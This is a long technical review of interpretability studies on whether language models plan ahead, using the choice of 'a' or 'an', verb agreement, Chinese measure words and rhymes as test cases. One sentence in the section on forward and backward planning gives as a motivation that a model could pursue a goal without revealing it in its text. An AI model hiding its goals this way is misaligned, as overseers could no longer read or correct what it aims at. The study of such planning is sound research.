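Miller and Neo used congruence to look for similar neurons. One in layer 28 promotes both "though" and "however", so its activation was a poor predictor of either word alone. They got much cleaner results by searching for pairs of a neuron and a token that matched each other far better than either matched any alternative. The best pair was a neuron in layer 33 and the token "i", without a leading space.

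Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that such output neurons are common in the later layers of GPT-2 Medium. Some raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Others lower the scores of a set, and these become much more common at the very end of the network. The same set often has several neurons of both kinds. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that together they give a more reliable estimate than one neuron could, because their errors are partly independent. Other neurons like these could produce the other half of the preference for "an".

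They also compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting values. In one copy, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were active at nearly the same times as a neuron in the others. So another model probably has no close match for neuron 892, even if it has the same design and training text. It may do the same job with several neurons.

### Neurons that follow token frequency

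Miller and Neo suspected that small models fall back on "a" because it is more frequent. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, described neurons in 2024 that could produce such a preference without any information about the coming word. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If a neuron does this with strength c, its effect on the article is

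change in (z(an) − z(a)) = c × ln(f(an) / f(a))

where f is a token's frequency. For "an" and "a", the logarithm is about −1.8. A neuron with c = −0.5 would therefore add 0.9 to the difference and make "an" about 2.5 times as probable relative to "a" as before, whatever the sentence was about.

Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M because its training text is public and they could count how often each token occurs in it. The less certain the model was, the closer its probabilities came to these frequencies. They found the neurons by setting each one in the last layer to its average activation and checking how much of the resulting effect disappeared when they held the frequency component of the logits constant.

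One of the neurons, number 417, unexpectedly brought the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by lowering the probability of common tokens and raising that of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model is otherwise biased towards common tokens, beyond what their frequency justifies. Since they also found frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small, this lends some support to the suspicion that GPT-2 Large gives "an" too little probability. The support is weak because "an" is itself one of the most common tokens. A general bias towards common tokens would lower its probability relative to "a" but raise it relative to almost every other token.

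Another group, the entropy neurons, can change the probability of "an" without changing which article is more probable. They enlarge the final state in directions that hardly affect the logits, and the normalisation then shrinks the rest of the state, and with it the logits. If "an" leads "a" by 2 logits, it is about 7.4 times as probable. Halving all the logits reduces that ratio to about 2.7.

### Attention heads that recognise a context

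Neuron 892 raises the probability of "an" near the end of the network, which leaves open what activates the neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) examines this question for neurons of the same type, which strongly promote a particular token. Neo and colleagues selected 40 such neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and collected the prompts that activated each one most. They then looked at the attention heads in earlier layers. Each attention layer has several heads that work side by side, and the researchers measured how well each head's output matched the neuron's input weights. A close match means that the head helps to activate the neuron.

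Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One activated a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". A neuron for "number" received input from one head in phrases such as "number one" and from another in "mobile number" and "passport number". The same neuron can thus promote a word in several contexts.

The results are less clear across the whole set of neurons than in the examples. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head was active, then use it to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The predictions scored about 0.58 out of 1 on average, somewhat better than a random baseline. When they ablated a head, the probability of the token fell more on prompts where the head had been active, but the changes were small. Other heads may have the same effect or compensate when one is ablated.

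"An" follows thousands of different contexts, and in GPT-2 Large many of them raise its score through the same neuron, so they share at least the last step. This is evidence against the strictest form of lookup, in which each stored context has its own separate route to the output.

The steps before neuron 892 could still be lookup. A head that detects "as early" and activates a neuron for "as" works much like Nguyen's wildcard rules, which match a phrase with one word left open. If many such detectors activated the same few output neurons, the model would still be looking up contexts in a table. Some earlier work, cited by Neo and colleagues, treats an MLP as a memory in which each neuron's input weights are a key and its output weights are the stored value. Neuron 892 also fits this description, except that its key is partly the embedding of "an" rather than a pattern in the text. Either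 a detector for "apple tree" or a forecast of the word "apple" could supply that embedding.

### Tracing the neurons behind a choice

Researchers can now trace such connections more systematically. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did so for another grammatical choice, whether a singular or plural verb follows a subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They used Llama 3.1 8B and ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each contributed to the difference between the two verb forms. They then kept only the highest-ranked neurons and set the others to their average activations. The measure of success resembles the recovery formula:

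faithfulness = (difference with the circuit − difference with no neurons) / (difference with the full model − difference with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average value. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. This makes it less likely that one neuron fully explains the choice between "a" and "an", although the two tasks and models differ too much to compare their numbers directly.

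A single neuron can still have a large effect. Arora and colleagues gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and rescaled the activation of one neuron in layer 23. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas"). The neuron has this effect for many states, so it seems to contribute to a general step that names a state's capital.

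The method also measures connections between neurons, so it could identify what activates a neuron like 892. An experimenter could trace the neuron's inputs in sentences that call for "an apple", "an owl" and "an hour". If each sentence used a different set of phrase detectors, that would be evidence for lookup or direct association. If the same earlier neurons were active in all three, and also when other descriptions led to the same nouns, the model would have a more general way of choosing the article. The results may be difficult to interpret, since the verb circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

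## Does the model represent the noun before it writes the article?

Neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large could raise the score of "an" whether or not the model has forecast the word after the article. Hanna and Ameisen looked for that forecast using sentences that describe a noun without naming it, so the model has to infer "accountant" from "handles financial records". In the Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters, they found features for "accountant" that are active at "is", before the article. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Strengthening them made "an" more likely in sentences where a model had wrongly preferred "a".

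### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, the model's representation of a coming word causes it to produce that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier text that suits the word, such as the "an" before "accountant". They call this planning latent because it happens in the model's internal states, without any written reasoning. They study it partly because a model that planned well in this way could work towards a goal without revealing it in its text.

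Earlier studies often used a weaker standard. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, and treated its ability to predict later words as a sign of planning. But a probe could also predict the later output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence requires no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one such study. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the state at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would name. When they replaced that state with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal, every model they tested named the other animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The models may have recomputed the original animal from the earlier words of the prompt,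 which were unchanged. The probe's success is still poor evidence of planning, because the animal usually followed words like "a small, curious", which would suit many other animals.

### How a transcoder finds features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so there may be no "accountant neuron" to find. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders instead. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate one MLP. It receives the same input h, turns it into a long list of feature activations z, and uses them to reconstruct the MLP's output:

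z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The transcoders for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer. A transcoder is trained to reconstruct the output accurately while keeping nearly all its features at zero on any given input. Since few features are active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises most.

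The next step is to find out how the features affect one another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the method of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers run the model on one prompt and replace its MLPs with transcoders. They add a correction for everything the transcoders get wrong, so that the output stays the same. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. For two features at the same position, leaving aside the normalisation factor and any route through attention, the contribution is

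effect of feature i on feature j = z(i) × (out(i) · in(j))

where out(i) is the list of numbers that feature i adds to the residual stream, and in(j) is the list of weights with which feature j reads it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an "accountant" feature has an activation of 3 and that the product of the two lists is 0.5. It then adds 1.5 to the input of the other feature.

A program computes these effects for thousands of features and discards the least influential ones. The rest make up a feature circuit, a diagram of how the prompt's words led to the prediction. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name each group.

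### From "financial records" to "an"

In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the accountant prompt, the job description activates features for accountants and accounting. These activate features that Hanna and Ameisen label say "acc", which raise the score of the token "accountant" or its opening letters. The noun's features also activate features labelled say "a/an", which directly raise the score of the article. All of this happens at the word "is", so the model represents the noun while it is choosing the article.

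The "accountant" features seem to represent the word wherever it is relevant, including in text that has already mentioned an accountant, and not only during planning. This fits the forecast account, in which a model learns facts about a word once and uses them in many kinds of sentence. But it also makes the features ambiguous, because a feature for accounting might represent either the expected noun or the topic, and a topic could make "an" more likely by direct association.

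The circuit comes from one example in a larger dataset. Hanna and Ameisen collected 108 professions and 350 other concrete nouns, had Claude 4 Sonnet write a description of each, and removed or rewrote the poor ones. Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". Before each prompt, they added a randomly chosen sentence from the same dataset, such as the one about a biologist, because without an example the models often continued with something other than an article. About three-quarters of these sentences would contain "a", so a model that only copied the article from the example would usually write "a".

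A lack of vocabulary does not explain the smaller models' poor recall of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the models generally completed the sentence with the intended noun more than 60 per cent of the time, and the larger ones more than 80 per cent. But "an" rules out most competing nouns, so these figures overstate how often the models had predicted the right noun before the article.

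### Removing and strengthening the noun

To test whether the noun's features affect the article, Hanna and Ameisen first needed a rule for finding them. They counted a feature if it was active at "is" and raised the score of the expected noun or its beginning. They also counted it if the noun occurred in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then changed the activations of these features and added the resulting difference to the MLP's output:

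change = W_dec (z′ − z)

where z′ is the list of activations after the change. On prompts that a model had answered correctly, they set the noun's features to zero. On prompts that it had answered wrongly, they multiplied them by five.

When the right answer was "an", zeroing the features lowered its probability, and multiplying them raised it a lot. Multiplying them also raised it in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the effect was slightly larger in larger models. When the right answer was "a", neither change had much effect.

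This difference is easy to explain if "a" is the default. Without its forecast of "bookkeeper", a model can still predict "a" from the article's general frequency, and most other nouns it might predict also take "a". The circuits show a similar difference. When a model correctly chose "an", more of the total influence on its prediction passed through the noun's features than when it got "an" wrong. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. So the evidence for planning comes almost entirely from the 105 nouns that take "an". A model may get most indefinite articles right without using a forecast of the noun.

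Hanna and Ameisen zeroed the noun features only where the model was right and strengthened them only where it was wrong. Because any disruption could make correct answers worse, they ran the same test on an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active at "is". Zeroing these sometimes harmed the prediction, but multiplying them by five didn't improve it. The improvement from strengthening the noun features is therefore more convincing than the harm from zeroing them, since it is hard to produce by accident.

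Neither result settles whether the features represent a noun or a topic, as swapping "accountant" for "bookkeeper" could.

The model could also combine direct association with a forecast of the noun. The noun's features carry only a modest share of the influence, and Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest comes from features that promote "a" and "an" alike. Some of it could equally come from direct links between "financial records" and "an". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar mixture in Gemma-2 2B in a joint review by researchers from five organisations. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then for Austin, but its circuit also contains shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin.

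### Does the noun raise "an" directly?

The "accountant" features might happen to point partly towards "an" and raise its score directly. If another part of the model raised the scores of both articles whenever one was due, this small increase would be enough to select "an", without any step that determines which article the noun needs.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun's features while freezing all the others at their original values. The noun could then affect the article's score directly but could not activate the "say a/an" features. The effects became much weaker. Zeroing the noun's features did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the large improvement in the first experiment must therefore pass through later features.

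They also strengthened noun features while models continued fragments of children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but much less often put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is weaker support for the same conclusion, because a story can introduce an accountant with "the" or "her". The result also suggests that the noun's features influence the article mainly when the sentence already calls for one.

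The frozen-feature test overcomes the objection it addresses, but it doesn't show what the intermediate features do. They may detect a property that "accountant" shares with "owl" and "hour", or the model may have a separate link from each noun to its article. Kim and Lee used another method and found that small models predict the trigger word before the article, but they also leave open the exact steps between predicting the word and choosing the article.

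A circuit for one prompt is a poor tool for answering this question. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such circuits to a record of one run of a program. A circuit can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but can't directly show how it adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up a continuous pattern into separate pieces. Other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, yet transcoders applied to the same task produced what looked like entries in an addition table. Transcoders could break up the "vowel sound" direction that Kim and Lee found in embeddings in the same way, so different features in the circuits for "accountant", "owl" and "hour" would not prove that the model stores each article separately.

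### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

Hanna and Ameisen use a task about verbs to answer the objection that "an" requires no planning if the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and "an" is just its first token. In one example, there were 2 cats and 1 went away, and the prompt ends with "Now, there". The model should continue with "is" if one animal remains and "are" otherwise, so the verb depends on a number that comes after it.

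There are 360 such prompts, made from numbers between 1 and 9 and a list of ten animals. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters chose "is" whenever it was correct, while the smaller ones mostly failed. The smaller models could still do the subtraction, since they almost always wrote the correct number when given either verb, even in sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The models that succeeded often had features for "1" at the position before the verb. Zeroing these features made "is" less likely, and multiplying features for "1" in smaller models that had failed made it more likely.

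The verb task shows that the articles are not a special case. A model is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a single expression, although "there is 1" is fairly common. The task does not show how the model treats "an accountant", because it could plan its verbs and still store some articles with their nouns.

Another experiment by Hanna and Ameisen provides better evidence on that point, although they ran it to check whether small models could find the right noun. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 per cent of the time, producing errors such as "a accountant". A model that stored the noun only as the second half of "an accountant" should rarely write it after "a", so in these cases, at least, the intended noun does not depend on its article.

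### Why the mid-sized models fail

Models that often get "an" wrong already have the features that lead to it. To find out what these models lack, Hanna and Ameisen counted the active noun features on prompts that call for "an".

| Parameters | Chooses "an" when correct | Chooses "is" when correct | Active noun features on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely, if ever | Few |
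| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly less often than by chance | Many when it is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Many when it is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases, slightly fewer when it is wrong |

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters therefore seem to fail mainly because they don't activate the noun's features strongly enough before the article. Multiplying those features by five often helped, so the connections from the noun to the article must exist. The largest model's remaining errors probably have another cause, since its noun features are usually active even when it makes them. Transcoders can miss features, so the low counts in the smallest models could partly reflect how well the transcoders fit them.

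In the mid-sized models, the same mechanism works on some nouns and not on others, which is evidence against a sharp division between models that plan and models that don't.

All the models so far had received further training to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, which had learned only to continue text. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-trained versions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model sometimes chose it correctly, while the instruction-trained version never did. The ability to choose "an" must therefore come from ordinary next-token prediction. However, only the instruction-trained models learned to choose the verb "is" reliably. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because instruction training includes a good deal of mathematics.

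### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The same models did much worse in Spanish. A description of a sea animal with eight tentacles should lead to "el pulpo" ("the octopus"), with "el" because "pulpo" is masculine. Hanna and Ameisen used 411 nouns, and no model chose the feminine "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it. Changing the noun features had little effect, mostly because few were active. Those that were responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Qwen-3's Spanish may be too weak for a fair test.

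Chinese is a better test, because Qwen-3 handles it well. A Chinese speaker has to put a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that lead up to different nouns, such as "bird" in a sentence about singing from a cage. For every combination of sentences, they suppressed the noun features in one, added those from the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other noun's measure word. The success rate generally rose with model size, from 20 to 52 per cent.

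This experiment is in one respect more informative than the ones on "a" and "an", because it swaps one noun for another instead of weakening or strengthening the same noun. But it uses only ten sentences, and the swap also changes the topic. About half of the effect remained when the other features were frozen, so direct effects matter more here than with English articles. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. "Say 'an'" has no such connection with accountants, since the choice of article doesn't depend on what the noun means.

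### Rhymes in Qwen-3

Planning a rhyming couplet requires much more foresight than choosing an article, because a poet who chooses the final rhyme in advance can make the whole second line lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the five Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and had them complete each couplet. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels are counted as a rhyme.

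The circuits suggest that the models usually write most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Partway through this line, features that indicate the line will soon end become active. They make attention retrieve the sound of "stayed", which then helps to select "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features near the beginning of the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

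They tested the two conditions separately. For forward planning, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the best of them rhymed only 60 per cent of the time without the intervention.

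Backward planning also requires the rest of the line to lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that line. It did so about equally often from both. The line's wording had changed, in the larger models by more than random sampling would explain, but the change didn't noticeably help the model reach the new rhyme.

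The largest models may sometimes plan a few words ahead. Some circuits contained features for a particular word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced suitable phrases, including "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the continuations contained the word, led up to it with suitable wording and remained coherent.

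### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning over a whole line comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme at the end.

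The "rabbit" features also activated features for setting up a comparison, which led to the words "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to wording that suited "habit". Hanna and Ameisen failed to find this kind of backward planning in Qwen-3's couplets. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break.

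Lindsey and colleagues then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence of forward planning, but the percentage doesn't measure how well each line prepared for its last word. For example, "Upon the meadow's verdant green" prepares for "green", while "who tried to be helpful and green" hardly does.

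The study demonstrates backward planning in a few examples but does not establish how common it is. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *What's the plan?* points out that outside researchers cannot reproduce the results because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model.

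Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a similar plan at the line break in open models. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, but replacing that state had almost no effect on the rhyme. These models continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break mattered, and replacing its state there produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The Qwen3-32B results fit those of Hanna and Ameisen, and they show again that a successful probe is not enough to establish that a model uses the information the probe detects.

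### Separate skills for separate tasks

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 has no single planning mechanism. In the tasks where it succeeds, features for an upcoming word usually activate later features that adjust the text before that word. These later features differ between tasks, and a model may learn them for "an" without learning them for verbs or rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen expect a model to learn a planning skill sooner if the task is simple, common and important for predicting its training text. Larger models have room for more such skills.

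Ordinary training may also slow the development of planning, because it always supplies the correct text so far, whatever the model would have written. A model that prefers "a" before "accountant" incurs a penalty for that token, but it then receives "an" and can predict the noun from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training would encourage planning more if models had to continue from their own mistakes, as they do in some forms of reinforcement learning. Articles are a favourable case for planning even in ordinary training, because each missed "an" brings an immediate penalty. In a couplet, many different words could lead up to the same rhyme, so a model that doesn't take the rhyme into account until the end of the line incurs only a small penalty on each earlier word.

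## Does changing the expected word change the article?

Strengthening or weakening "accountant" inside a model changes the probability of "an", but the expected noun stays the same. A more direct test, tried in two 2026 studies, is to make the model expect a different word and see whether the article changes too. Kim and Lee changed only the information about whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, and the article switched in most cases. *What's the plan?* pushed models from one answer towards another, such as from "eye" to "heart", and both the noun and the article shifted. Neither study rules out that the intervention changed the article directly rather than through the expected word.

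### Finding the next word before the article

Kim and Lee first looked for the expected word in the model's state before the article. They used FutureLens, a method from 2023 that tests whether the state at one position already indicates the token after next. One of their Wikipedia examples contains the words "as a member of the Justice League". At "as", the model predicts "a". It then receives "a" and predicts "member" from its final state at that position. Kim and Lee trained a map that turns the state at "as" into an imitation of the final state at "a":

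F(h) = W h + b

Here h is the state at "as" after a given layer, W is a table of learned weights and b is a list of constants. Applying the unembedding to F(h) gives a probability Q(w) for each word w that might follow the article. The training program adjusts W and b to make this sum as small as possible on average:

Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w)), summed over all tokens w

P(w) is the model's own probability for w, given the article. The sum is zero when Q and P are the same.

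For each of their three small models, they trained a map for every layer on 90,000 examples and tested it on 10,000 others, with equal numbers of "a" and "an" overall. At the best layers, which were all late in the network, the map's five most likely words included the true next word about 90 per cent of the time.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen words in place of the articles. In a sentence about "sub-atomic particles", for example, the map had to predict "particles" from the state before "atomic". It did much worse on these words than on articles. This suggests that just before an article, models have an unusually clear forecast of the word that will follow it, as we would expect if they use this forecast to choose between "a" and "an".

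But the control task is also harder because a map for random words has to allow for thousands of possible tokens between the state and the word it predicts, while a map for articles has to allow for only two. The word "the" would be a better control, because it is a single token and its spelling doesn't depend on the next sound. If the map did equally well before "the", the forecast would still be real, but we would have no reason to think it is specially connected with choosing between "a" and "an".

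The 90 per cent also comes only from examples where the article in the text was the model's top-1 prediction and the next word was its top-1 prediction after that. It therefore measures how often the word is already detectable before the article when the model is about to get both right, not how often models foresee the next word in ordinary text. Kim and Lee applied the same filter to the random words, so the filter alone can't explain the difference between the two conditions, but it probably favours common phrases. A model could predict "member" after "as a" from a stored phrase, so a successful forecast doesn't by itself count against lookup.

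### Replacing the expected sound

The next step was to change one property of the forecast. Kim and Lee already had a direction d in the embeddings that separates words that take "an" from words that take "a". They now needed the corresponding direction in the state before the article. For this purpose they had restricted W to rotations and reflections, which are easy to reverse by swapping the table's rows and columns. (Maps without this restriction were no more accurate at their best layers.) The reversed table Wᵀ gives the direction

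s = Wᵀ d

For each layer, they calculated the average coordinate along s for training examples with "a" and for those with "an". In a new example they then replaced the coordinate with the average for the other article:

h′ = h − (h · s) s + m s

Suppose the averages are −2 for "a" and 3 for "an" (the numbers here are invented). If the model is about to write "a" and its state has a coordinate of −1.5, the intervention changes that coordinate to 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

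They did this on 1,000 examples where the model preferred "a" and 1,000 where it preferred "an". At the best layer of each small model, the top-1 article switched in roughly 84 to 90 per cent of cases. The original article's probability fell and the other's rose in the same late layers.

They then repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and the French and Italian models from their earlier tests. These three models have separate input and output tables, so Kim and Lee took d from the unembedding.

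| Model | True word in the map's top five, before articles | Same, before random words | Articles switched by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small English models | About 90% | Much lower | 84–90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie-7B (French) | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva-7B (Italian) | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, steering changed "an" to "a" in 92.5 per cent of cases and "a" to "an" in 79.7 per cent, as one would expect if the model also generally prefers "a". In French, steering changed "l'" to "le" or "la" slightly more often (78.7 per cent) than the reverse (71.1 per cent). The two Italian figures were almost equal. The results are therefore not limited to small models, to English or to models that share a table for input and output.

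### Could the steering write the article directly?

Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the next word and use its sound to choose the article. Their steering would support this if it changed the expected sound and later layers then chose a different article. But the steering works only in the last few layers, where few or no later layers remain to make that choice.

For French and Italian, the reported switches come from the final layer. Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow it, so a change to the state there can affect the article only by changing its score directly. If the intervention moves the state by an amount δ along s, then, leaving aside the normalisation, the effect in English would be

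change in (z(an) − z(a)) = δ × s · (u(an) − u(a))

where u(an) and u(a) are the unembedding's lists of numbers for the two articles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a" leads by 3 logits, δ is 10 and the product of s with the difference between the lists is 0.4. The intervention adds 4, and "an" now leads by 1. It has the same effect whether or not the state contains a forecast of a noun.

In Llama-3.3-70B, steering worked best at layer 78 of 80. The model can still do a little processing after that layer, but most of the effect could be direct.

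A direction derived from the sound of the next word also raises the score of an article, possibly because of how Kim and Lee trained the map. The map imitates the state at the article, which the model computes after it has received "a" or "an". After "an", that state favours words that start with a vowel sound because the article rules out the others. To imitate this, the map needs information about which article is coming. The late state before the article contains that information because the model is about to write the article.

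In the invented example about financial records, "accountant" is the most likely noun but "a" is the more likely article. If the text continues with "a bookkeeper", the example passes the filter, because the model predicts "a" and then "bookkeeper". The map has to predict "bookkeeper" from a state in which "accountant" is still the most likely noun. It can do so if it learns that a state about to produce "a" leads to a word that starts with a consonant sound. The map then infers the sound from the article, which is the reverse of the order in the forecast account. Reversing such a map turns "the next word starts with a vowel sound" into "write 'an'", and steering along that direction switches the article even if the model never used a forecast.

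The filter makes this worse because it keeps only examples where the article the model rates more likely is the one in the text. No training example pairs a state that favours "a" with a continuation of "an" and a vowel-initial word, so nothing in the training data teaches the map to separate the expected sound from the chosen article.

None of the controls excludes this explanation. The random words and the comparison between restricted and unrestricted maps test the forecast, not the steering. Kim and Lee don't report steering along other directions or checking whether the expected word changed along with the article. They acknowledge that an additional map gives only a limited account of the mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen tested for direct effects with features for nouns, so their test can't show whether Kim and Lee's direction acts the same way.

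The order of events in the network fits the forecast account better. In French and Italian, the map already predicts the next word well from the middle layers, but steering works only near the end. A model that computes the noun first and then the article would show this pattern. That steering fails in the middle layers isn't evidence against a forecast, because the state would still represent the original noun, and later layers could derive the vowel sound from it again. However, a model that chooses the article separately, through direct links from the context to "an", could also forecast the noun early for some other purpose.

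A better test would remove the part of s that directly raises either article's score, then steer with the rest a few layers before the end. If the article still switched, later layers must have used the information. The experimenter could also apply the map to the altered state to check whether the forecast had moved from "bookkeeper" to something like "auditor".

### Steering from one answer to another

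*What's the plan?* describes an experiment that changes the noun itself. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 write 30 short questions, like those in a children's quiz, about each of 100 nouns. They kept the questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly. They then formed ten pairs from the nouns that had enough questions left, matching a noun that takes "an" with a similar noun that takes "a", such as "eye" and "heart", "elephant" and "whale", or "airport" and "hospital". They count these as 20 pairs because they steered in both directions.

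Two answered examples preceded each question, one with the answer "a bicycle" and the other with "an airplane". They showed the model that an answer should start with an article, without favouring either form.

To steer from "elephant" to "whale", they ran 13 questions about each animal through the model and recorded its state near the end of the question. They then computed the steering vector

v = 1.5 × (average state for "whale" − average state for "elephant")

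and added it to the state at a single token while the model processed a new question about an elephant. They tried the last word of the question, the question mark and the line break after it, in each of the middle 80 per cent of layers, and reported the most effective combination for each model. In most cases this was the last word. The question mark was best for the Llama and Qwen models when the question suited both nouns, as with "What large mammal is endangered?"

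The experiment covered 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering made the target noun appear more often in the answers. It worked quite well on neutral questions, but when a question clearly pointed to the other noun, the target appeared far less often than in answers to questions that pointed to the target. The researchers think information about the answer is probably spread over several positions and layers, so a change at one token can't replace all of it.

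In all 23 models, steering an answer from "elephant" towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. This happened with both kinds of question.

Choosing the best of many positions and layers for each model makes the effects look larger than they would if the position and layer were fixed beforehand. With only five test questions per noun, the exaggeration could be large. This selection is less likely to explain why the articles shifted in the right direction in every model.

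### Did the noun bring about the change of article?

The vector in this experiment cannot directly raise the score of "a", because the word "Answer" and a colon come between the question and the article. Attention has to carry some of the changed information forward to the position where the model predicts the article. This makes the experiment stronger than Kim and Lee's in one respect, but the information carried forward could be about the article as well as the noun.

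Every pair combines a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a". Averaging over 13 questions removes much of what differs between individual whale questions, but the answers to all of them begin with "a", and the answers to all the elephant questions begin with "an". If the model has begun to prepare the article by the end of the question, the vector includes that preparation. Steering towards "whale" would then also steer towards "a", and the article could change even if the noun did not cause the change.

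Pairs of nouns that take the same article would be a useful control. Steering from "elephant" to "owl" should change the noun and leave "an" in place. An experimenter could also average the ten vectors that lead from an "an" noun to an "a" noun. The average should mostly reflect the change of article rather than particular nouns such as "whale" or "heart", so subtracting it from each vector would test whether the rest still changes the article.

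The influence could also run from article to noun. If steering makes the model write "a", "elephant" no longer fits and "whale" becomes more likely, even if the vector has no direct effect on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's models wrote the intended noun much less often after the wrong article, which shows that the article can affect the noun. *What's the plan?* counts target nouns and articles separately, so its totals don't show which of the two led to the other.

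*What's the plan?* examined this for verbs in a small experiment with Gemma3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began with "Now there", and the model had to continue with "is 1" or "are 3". For each answer, the experiment used 30 questions to compute the steering vector and 10 to test it.

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Target verb appeared | Target number appeared |
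|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

On the question about keys, steering towards "1" produced "is" in 93 per cent of attempts and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". Changing the verb was therefore not enough to change the number in this example, so the steering vector must have contained something about the number. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that the model plans the answer and derives the verb from it.

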